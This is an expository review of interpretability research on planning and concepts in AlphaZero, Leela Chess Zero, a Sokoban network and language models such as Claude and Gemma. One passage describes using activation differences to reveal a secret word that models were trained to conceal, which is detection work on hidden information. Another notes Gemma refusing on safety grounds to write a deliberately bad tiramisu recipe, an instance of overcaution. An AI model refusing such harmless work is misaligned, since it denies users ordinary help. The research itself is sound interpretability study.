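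The study gives decent evidence that a very strong player can learn to predict more of AlphaZero's choices in unfamiliar positions after studying a dozen or so examples. This is a version of the prediction test in which a person does the predicting. The study gives much less evidence that the players learned the particular concepts in the vectors.

### A bishop move and its purpose

In one published puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster played the bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as textbooks advise. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop drops back to e3. White's only gain from the detour is that Black's pawn now stands on h6.

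Black castles, and both sides capture on d4, which leaves White's queen there. Black's knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. Instead of moving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six, with no immediate way to win the material back. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and without that pawn move the sacrifice would lose.

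In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, but improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four after the teaching phase.

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but that would describe a lot of good chess. They also computed how the concept's vector relates to named concepts, and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. They acknowledge that the common thread may not be immediately clear, and argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new idea sound like an old one, and that a truly novel concept might need a new term. This is a fair point,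 but a loose collection of difficult positions would also be hard to name, and the study has no good way to distinguish a new concept from such a collection.

The method has other acknowledged limits. It finds only sparse, linear vectors, so it would miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. It also looks for a single concept behind each plan, while a real plan may combine several. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) searches for concepts that span several moves, using a learned dictionary of features.

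### New words for a language model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, the last of whom also worked on the chess study, think people will need new words for the concepts machines learn. Grandmasters can discuss each other's play because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin", but there are no such terms for a network's own concepts. The researchers' method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents this word.

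The researchers used a new word to capture what Google's model Gemma scores as a good answer. Gemma wrote several replies to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, but Gemma gives almost everything a 4. A high-scoring tiramisu recipe was effusive, and the request for a bad one produced a refusal on safety grounds. These answers do show a reader something about what Gemma scores highly, but the existing word "effusive" already describes it.

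In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma chat model new words for seven behaviours, including flattery and one-sentence answers, using only examples. They then gave Gemma a questionnaire about what each word meant, had a Gemini model condense the answers into a written instruction, and used the instruction in place of the word. On a scale where 0 is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100 is the behaviour in the training examples, the new words averaged 92 and the written instructions 83.

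Single-word synonyms did much worse, averaging 39 even when the researchers picked the best one for each behaviour. Some were also baffling, such as "lack", which Gemma gave for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" passes their test because it changes a model's behaviour, even though a person could not make sense of it as a definition.

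These seven behaviours all had human names already. Another new word, for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable, came closer to the situation in chess. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead. A user can request these answers without knowing what makes them probable.

Natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic, don't require anyone to pick the behaviour in advance. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how one language model writes an English description of an activation and a second model reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions can include concepts the researchers did not expect. The two models might also drift into a code that people can't read. According to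 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), their training starts with summaries written by Claude, partly to keep the text readable. This probably also biases the descriptions towards ideas that English already expresses well.

Researchers can sometimes check such descriptions against a known answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. For most of the models, descriptions of how their activations differed from the original model's revealed the word. But the secret was an ordinary word, and researchers have no known answer to check against when a concept is unfamiliar.

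All of these checks on language models use another model as the reader. The chess study tested people, comparing their moves with AlphaZero's preferred ones. Researchers could run a similar test with Gemma by showing people pairs of replies with Gemma's scores, then asking them to predict which reply in new pairs Gemma would score higher. A control group would see shuffled scores. This test wouldn't need world champions, so it could be far larger than the chess study. However, AlphaZero's ideas are worth learning because they win games against the best players in the world, while Gemma's scores may be no better a guide to a good answer than the participants' own judgment.

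## Evidence that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves

Schut and colleagues took AlphaZero's plans from its tree search. Without search, in a single pass, Leela's policy network often finds moves that make sense only because of a later move. Jenner and colleagues asked how it does this. The network might look ahead, representing future moves in its activations and using them to choose the present one, or it might have learned many rules about what good moves tend to look like.

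In the puzzle the researchers use as their running example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. When Black's pawn on h7 captures the knight, the h-file opens and White's rook on d4 can give mate on h4. Without that rook move, White has only lost a knight. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the knight move is the first, the capture is the second and the rook move is the third.

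### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Even human players can judge many positions without calculating, so the researchers looked for positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Many are easy for anyone who knows the usual patterns, so they discarded those that a much weaker network could solve.

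The weaker network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, and Leela has 109 million. A puzzle passed only if Little Demon 2 gave every move by the winning side a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the second is in doubt. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

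These filters favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The filters also exclude every puzzle that Leela gets wrong, including those where it computes the winning move and then rejects it.

The researchers also used Little Demon 2, the weaker network, to choose the altered positions for activation patching. A program made a few hundred small changes to each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The researchers kept the changes that brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log-odds for it by no more than 0.2. Of these, they picked the one that least affected Little Demon 2's move probabilities overall. They avoided obvious changes because these would alter activations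 all over the board, and patching would then make many parts of Leela seem important. In the example, the change is on h6, which lies between the rook's landing square and the king.

### Patching the landing squares

The researchers overwrote Leela's activations on one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, overwriting h6 had the largest effect, and h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the last layers, overwriting g6, where the knight lands, had the largest effect. This was expected, because Leela computes a move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands. But in the middle layers, the largest effect came from overwriting h4, where the rook will land two moves later. Nothing in the network's design makes h4 important for a knight move to g6.

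Across the whole set, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88. For a move that starts at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.15$, so the probability falls to $0.15/1.15$, or 13%.

For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maximum effects average 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it picks the largest of 61 effects after the fact, yet the effect of the third move's square is still more than three times that average.

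The second move's landing square has no comparable effect when it differs from the first move's. The researchers aren't sure why, but one explanation they suggest is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### From the third move's square to the first

If the information on h4 influences the move to g6, some attention head has to carry it there, so the researchers patched the heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

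An attention head has a number for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information moves from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest number is the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting only that number to zero cut the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in layer 12 also fits the patching results, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

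Other heads seem to help calculate the consequences of the third move. The researchers inspected examples and found that, of the network's 360 heads, 22 have attention that follows knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information from its landing square to any square except the one the rook had come from. They used only puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, so that the move had later consequences to calculate. The log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking the right heads on a random square, had little effect.

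### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the third move's square matters, but not that its activations identify the third move. To test this, the researchers trained a probe with the same form as the attention calculation in L12H12:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c\big).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ come from training the probe. The probe takes the first move from Leela's output and scores every square as a possible landing square for the third move. The softmax then turns the 64 scores into probabilities.

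The probe identified the square of the third move in 92% of the test puzzles when it read the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right in 15% when it read a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the position itself gives some clues, but most of the accuracy depends on what Leela learned. The 92% applies only to puzzles with one forced line that Leela solves, where the third move is already predictable.

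The evidence does not show that Leela uses the direction this probe finds to choose its moves. In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but that random changes can do as much damage. He had no result in which inserting a different future move made Leela choose a first move that prepared for it. Such a result would be much stronger evidence than damaged play, because a network can fail for many reasons but is unlikely to switch to the right preparation by accident.

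The effects also vary widely between puzzles, and some puzzles show none even after the filtering. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, most effects are weaker, and in L12H12 the other 4,095 numbers together matter more than the one that links the third move to the first. Jenner adds in the paper's online announcement that the mechanisms seem much less common in randomly chosen positions. The evidence is good that Leela uses information about a particular future move in many sharp tactical positions, especially after sacrifices, but we can infer little from it about how Leela plays the rest of the game.

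### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the winning side's third and fourth turns. He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In three-move puzzles, L12H12 is most important when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

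L12H12 can also carry information from the fifth move's square to the first move's. It does so most clearly when the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth lands on a different one. This is the same pattern as in the knight sacrifice, but it starts two moves later, which suggests that Leela has a mechanism it can reuse at different distances. The rule has exceptions, and Cruz found it by comparing many groups of puzzles, some containing only about 50.

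Patching the fifth move's square has a clear effect in some groups and almost none in others. For the seventh move, the patching effects are small, and a probe for the landing square does only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz says that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for five moves is much stronger.

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time and reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines. To look for a second line, Cruz screened about four million puzzles for positions where Leela's probability was split mainly between two first moves, each with its own predictable continuation. Only 609 met all his conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line.

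Both lines therefore seem to influence Leela's output. But the two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that weakens one tends to raise the other. The network could be scoring each line separately without comparing them. The published groups contain 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with a single line. Jenner told Filan that in a few positions with two routes to mate, interfering with either one left Leela's evaluation high, while interfering with both made it drop. His team never found a way to test this across many puzzles.

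### Could Leela be recognising patterns?

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' announcement argued that a network could produce all of their evidence without looking ahead. Suppose Leela learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

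A network that relies on learned patterns has to check h4 to see whether its pattern applies. Overwriting the activations on h4 would therefore spoil its choice of move, information would have to travel from h4 to g6, and a probe might well pick out h4 as the important square, even though the network had no general way of working out what follows a move. Given an unfamiliar defence, a network that follows the moves could detect that a bishop blocks the mate, whereas a network that relies on patterns would need to have learned that exception.

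Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule about a king on h8 could extend to the mirror-image position, then to any pawn that can't protect a square because capturing would expose its king, and so on until it becomes a general method. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the attention heads are the best evidence of generality, because the same heads work in a broad range of positions, and that the probe is more open to dispute. Cruz's finding that L12H12 serves both the third and the fifth move also suggests generality, although Cruz concedes that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

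The objection seems right that patching can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that Leela needs the information on h4. The heads for knight, bishop and rook moves are evidence against the crudest form of pattern matching, in which Leela memorises each arrangement of pieces separately. But the reader already allowed that patterns might be built from general parts, such as a circuit that detects which squares a bishop can reach.

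Controlling the training data might settle this, but more patching won't. The reader proposed training a network to output both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove one tactical theme from the mate examples but leave it in the move examples. A network that judges mates by following its own predicted moves should still recognise mates with the missing theme. Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear, because the two outputs share most of the network and knowledge of a narrow theme might carry over from one to the other anyway.

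His own examples of generalisation suggest a better version. Researchers could remove from the training data every position in which a bishop blocks a rook's mate on one particular square, then all such blocks along the h-file, and then all blocked rook mates. After each removal, they would train a new network and test whether it still avoids sacrifices that a block would refute. If it fails when only one square is missing, it was relying on stored patterns. If it copes without the whole category, it has something much closer to look-ahead.

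### A more complete account of planning in Sokoban

Researchers know more about how planning works in a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network, which keeps an internal state and updates it repeatedly with the same weights. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure.

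The network stores its plan in path channels, each of which is a grid of activations for one direction. A high activation at a location means that when a box is there, the player will push it in that direction. The filters connecting these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, so each update can lengthen the planned path by applying the filters again. The path grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal.

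Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters pass back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and allows another route to replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

Researchers know where Leela represents some information about a future move and one of the routes by which that information affects the present move. In the Sokoban network, they also know how the plan is encoded, what extends it and what causes the network to drop it, which makes an explanation based on stored patterns much less plausible. But Sokoban is a far simpler game than chess. A Sokoban plan is a path across the same grid that the network's channels cover, so a researcher can see it almost directly. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues describe their explanation as partial.

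### Claude and the rhyming rabbit

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

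"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the word "rabbit" back through a sparse substitute for Claude, built from transcoder features. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features were active on the newline token at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", taken from another poem, Claude became likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The intervention worked only on the newline token.

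The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. In another poem, the first line ends in "light". Without intervention, Claude's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "rabbit" feature added, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

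Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Leela lacks a test like this, in which one plan is replaced with another and the rest of the line changes to fit.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute may have missed them in the rest, or Claude may not always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The rabbit poem therefore shows that a language model can plan, but not how common planning is.

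### Planning in other language models

Later researchers looked for the same thing in open-weight models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, came closest to repeating the chess experiments, because they also used probes and activation patching. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest models of all three families, a probe on the newline token predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe on the first word of the next line.

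Ma and Rui got a different result from patching. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the newline's activations from one to the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then rhymed with the line the activations came from up to 63% of the time. The rate stayed near zero in every other model. Those models used the rhyme word itself when producing the rhyme, and made little or no use of the information on the newline.

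In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the end of the first line to the newline token. Copying only what these five heads would have carried from the other rhyme word gave a rate of 57%, or 90% of the full effect. The mechanism is unusually compact, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each.

A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the goal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, include this in their definition of planning and start with a case where the lead-up is a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

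Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, but boosting random features did not help. So these models can plan one word ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen got mostly negative results when they tested whether language models plan the rhymes in couplets. When they steered the models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced it about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from second lines written with and without this steering, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with either line, so the earlier words in the steered lines did little to set up the rhyme. The models seem to start the second line without planning a particular ending, then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first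 line as they near the end.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached almost the opposite conclusion, calling implicit planning universal. They too steered models towards new rhymes. Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after steering towards words like "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether models prepare for a rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance.

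The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering still supplied the rhyme, which could have hidden some preparation in the line. Maar and colleagues' test kept only the second line, but "light" is such a likely ending for "bathed in a golden" that the model may have started preparing it just a few words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in their larger models that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies are consistent with a model that plans a few words ahead, which is less far than Claude planned the word "rabbit".

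Most of the models Maar and colleagues tested responded only to steering at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is close to changing the word itself, so a model that uses that word only when generating the rhyme would respond in the same way. Steering at the newline token is a stricter test, because that token carries no information about the rhyme unless the model has added it. This had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

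### How the chess and language evidence compare

Researchers have many more cases to test in chess than in rhyming poetry. Every chess puzzle came with its best line, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for the future move and could test 22,500 positions. Lindsey and colleagues traced one couplet in detail and then tested 25 poems. Maar and colleagues generated 1,000 couplets for each change of rhyme, but these covered only ten families of rhymes.

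The strength of the effects is harder to compare. The fall from 50% to 13% in Leela measures how much the intervention weakened the right answer, while the 70% for Claude and the 63% for Gemma-3-27B measure how often the model adopted a plan the researchers chose. The language results are more convincing evidence that the representation is a plan. Some of that advantage may come from the task, because a language model writes every word leading to its rhyme and can adjust the line to fit almost any ending. A chess network can't choose its opponent's replies, and most future moves a researcher might insert would lose.

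Researchers have also explained somewhat more of the mechanism for rhymes than of Leela's look-ahead. Five attention heads account for most of the newline's effect in Gemma-3-27B, and Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma2 9B that recover 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. In Leela, the most important single connection has a large effect in just over a tenth of the puzzles. But carrying a rhyme to the next line is a much simpler task than checking whether a sacrifice works, so this doesn't show that language models are easier to interpret in general.

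In both fields, the evidence comes from situations that researchers chose because planning was likely and the goal was easy to locate. When Ma and Rui tried their probes on ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on token frequency.

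## Correct moves that Leela computes and then rejects

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles that Leela fails even though a middle layer favours the winning move and the evidence of look-ahead is still there. This suggests that Leela can fail a puzzle without its look-ahead failing.

In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. Leela gives this capture a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13, and 6% in the final output. (The fifteen layers are numbered 0 to 14.) The top-ranked move in the final output is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses.

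### Reading a move from every layer

The probabilities for the middle layers come from the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for language models. It shows what a network would predict if it stopped partway. A language model produces its output by rescaling its last activations to a standard size and multiplying them by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token. The lens does the same with the activations $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer:

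$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \operatorname{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This can work because each layer adds its results to a running total, so the output stage can take the total after any layer as its input. This gives the same result as running the model with the contributions of all later layers set to zero.

Leela needs a different version because it rescales the running total inside every layer. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately:

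$$h'_\ell = \operatorname{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \operatorname{Att}(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \operatorname{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h'_\ell + \operatorname{FF}(h'_\ell)\big).$$

Leela's output stage, which computes move probabilities, normally receives activations that every layer has rescaled. A middle layer's activations haven't been through the later rescalings, so Sandmann and colleagues run them through the remaining layers with $\operatorname{Att}$ and $\operatorname{FF}$ set to zero and the rescaling kept. They then pass the activations for all 64 squares to the output stage.

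The lens used on Leela has no trained parts. The main alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that brings its prediction closer to the final output. That correction would tend to hide disagreements between earlier layers and the final output, which the lens was meant to detect.

A tournament tested whether the readings are meaningful by playing each layer's top moves against every other layer's, from 200 openings with both colours.

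| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Output | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little over the next six layers, and then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three. The last layer alone adds about 600, so when it drops a move, the change is usually correct.

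The preferred moves also change from layer to layer in a way a chess player can follow. In a puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the input stage favours queen moves, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check, and layer 12 favours bringing a rook to the side of the board where the king stands.

Language models are harder to read this way. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens gives what looks like noise in the middle layers. In one example, where a model has to follow "best" with "worst", a tuned lens reveals the relevant computation six layers earlier than the plain one. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the plain lens only on a model's last ten layers, partly because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. It treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

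Part of Leela's advantage over language models comes from the rules of chess. The last stage of its policy discards illegal moves, which typically leaves 30 or 40 options. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in a given sentence. A poor reading of Leela will therefore look more like a decision than a poor reading of a language model will.

### Forgotten puzzles

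Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning move is Leela's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They used nearly the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the winning side's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played, so Leela can finish the winning line but does not start it. The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

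In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player is at some point down material compared with the start. Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. The first figure is high partly because the filters favour sacrifices. A set of 10,000 general puzzles without those filters gives a fairer comparison: 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

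Leela's value output, which predicts a win, draw or loss, gives little sign that Leela has detected the win before the correct move is played. In forgotten puzzles, the average predicted chance of winning is only 21.6% at the start, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles, and rises to 75.6% after the correct move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the predicted chance of winning is higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. This seems to contradict Leela's choice, but it compares positions in which the move has already been played.

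A middle layer might also favour the right move for a bad reason, since early layers favour captures and 77.9% of the solutions are captures. In the mate in two, the queen's capture on f1 is already the top choice after layer 0, with 46%, and the next three choices are also queen captures. Leela can hardly have calculated a mate by then. The change at layer 12 is more informative, because the correct capture rises from 60% to 88% while the runner-up, another queen capture with check, falls from 23% to 3%.

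Repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles gives evidence that look-ahead contributes. In the mate in two, zeroing the one number in head L12H12 that links the future move's square to the present move's square cuts the output probability of the correct capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Some of the probability the move keeps after Leela rejects it therefore depends on look-ahead.

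Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead had put the correct move on top in the first place. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move leads after layer 13 and patching shows that look-ahead is present. Zeroing the same number in L12H12 removed the move from the top in 29.9% of them, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a comparable control. These effects are lower bounds, because the information may have other routes.

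In some of the forgotten puzzles, Leela probably works out the winning move and then drops it. In others, an early layer may have picked the move only because it was a capture. The correct move leads after layer 13 in 43.7% of the set, so in most of the puzzles another move has already overtaken it. The last layer's attention step raises that share to 63.4%. In those puzzles, the final feed-forward step puts another move ahead.

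### Steering Leela towards risk

Since the rejected moves are mostly sacrifices and the replacements mostly quiet, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They measured this with the hand-written Stockfish 8 concepts that McGrath and colleagues had used for their probes. If $c(s)$ is a concept's value in position $s$ and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ after layer $\ell$, the layer's preference for the concept is

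$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $s_m$ is the position after the move. A layer that favours castling, for example, will tend to score high on the safety of its own king. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king. The late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

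This is only a correlation, so they steered the network against the preference. For each concept, they found the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations most increases the output's preference for that concept, averaged over all squares and positions. They then added this direction to the activations on every square, or subtracted it, and counted how many of the 10,000 general puzzles Leela solved. To avoid overestimating how well the method works, they chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

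Reducing the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, tested as a control with their strength tuned in the same way, did much worse. With one fixed strength, steering made Leela solve 519 puzzles it had failed before and fail 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the larger forgotten set, which was not used to choose the setting.

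The 71.7% is hard to judge by itself because the unsteered network fails every puzzle in that set by definition, so a disturbance can only raise the score. The comparison with random directions uses the general set, where a disturbance can also lower it.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Together with the total of 519, these percentages imply that the general set has about 450 forgotten puzzles and that nearly half of the gains came from puzzles no layer had solved. One effect of steering is to make Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because their answers are usually aggressive, but this doesn't imply that Leela is too cautious in ordinary games.

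There is better evidence that steering also weakens the rejection. When the researchers steered at layer 2, the correct move's probability in the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered stayed close to normal through the middle layers. About three quarters of the improvement in log-odds appeared in the last layer. If steering had only helped Leela find the move, the improvement should have appeared earlier.

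The researchers also considered whether the steering direction might simply represent "play a capture or a check". Concepts that separate such moves from quiet ones tend to steer somewhat better, but the opponent-threats direction worked much better than this relation predicts. Overall, a learned preference for safety looks like a cause of the forgetting, though the experiments don't show how much of it this preference explains.

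### The training target

Leela's policy learns to imitate the search. If the search would also favour the quiet move in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do, and the fault would lie with the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have favored the correct move almost every time. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the layer 13 policy is closer to this target than the final output is, as measured by the training loss.

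The preference for safety may still lower the loss on average, even though the target doesn't cause the mistakes in these positions. Leela uses the same weights for every position, so a preference that helps in most of them can persist even if it fails in a rare sacrifice. The solved puzzles fit this explanation. In more than nine out of ten of them, the final output is closer to the target than the layer 13 policy is, and the layer 13 policy would get the first move wrong in almost a quarter. Simply removing the last layer would therefore make Leela worse.

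In actual play, Leela's search recovers most of the correct moves that its network rejects. The full engine finds the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can examine eight positions, and in 97.8% when it can examine 800.

### What follows for finding algorithms in networks

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network does not tell you what the network will do. Their conclusion is well supported as a warning. Researchers who study a mechanism only where the network succeeds, as Jenner and colleagues did, cannot notice when something else overrides it.

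The broader claim that Leela "computes" the solution in all 8,648 puzzles goes further than the evidence, because in many of them another move had already overtaken the solution by layer 13. The estimate of 450 forgotten puzzles among 10,000 suggests that forgetting is fairly rare in puzzles not selected for difficulty. A forecast based on look-ahead alone would probably do well on most of those puzzles and badly on hard sacrifices.

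The researchers can't say how the network implements its preference for safety, and Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents. Lin and colleagues explain one misjudged mate in more detail, feature by feature. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks, but the causal experiments cover only one network. Leela rescales its activations differently from most current language models, so the effect could depend partly on the architecture. No Leela network with the more common arrangement exists for comparison.

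### Correct answers that language models lose

The closest language-model case involves misleading examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens to follow models' answers through the layers on 14 classification tasks. The prompts contained a series of labelled texts to imitate, followed by a new text to classify. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way, so that all vegetables, for instance, might be labelled "sport".

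In the early layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples. The two accuracies diverged at around layer 13 or 14 on almost every task. With incorrect examples, the full model was right 37.4% of the time, but zeroing everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. With correct examples, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. In GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the gain with incorrect examples was less than a point.

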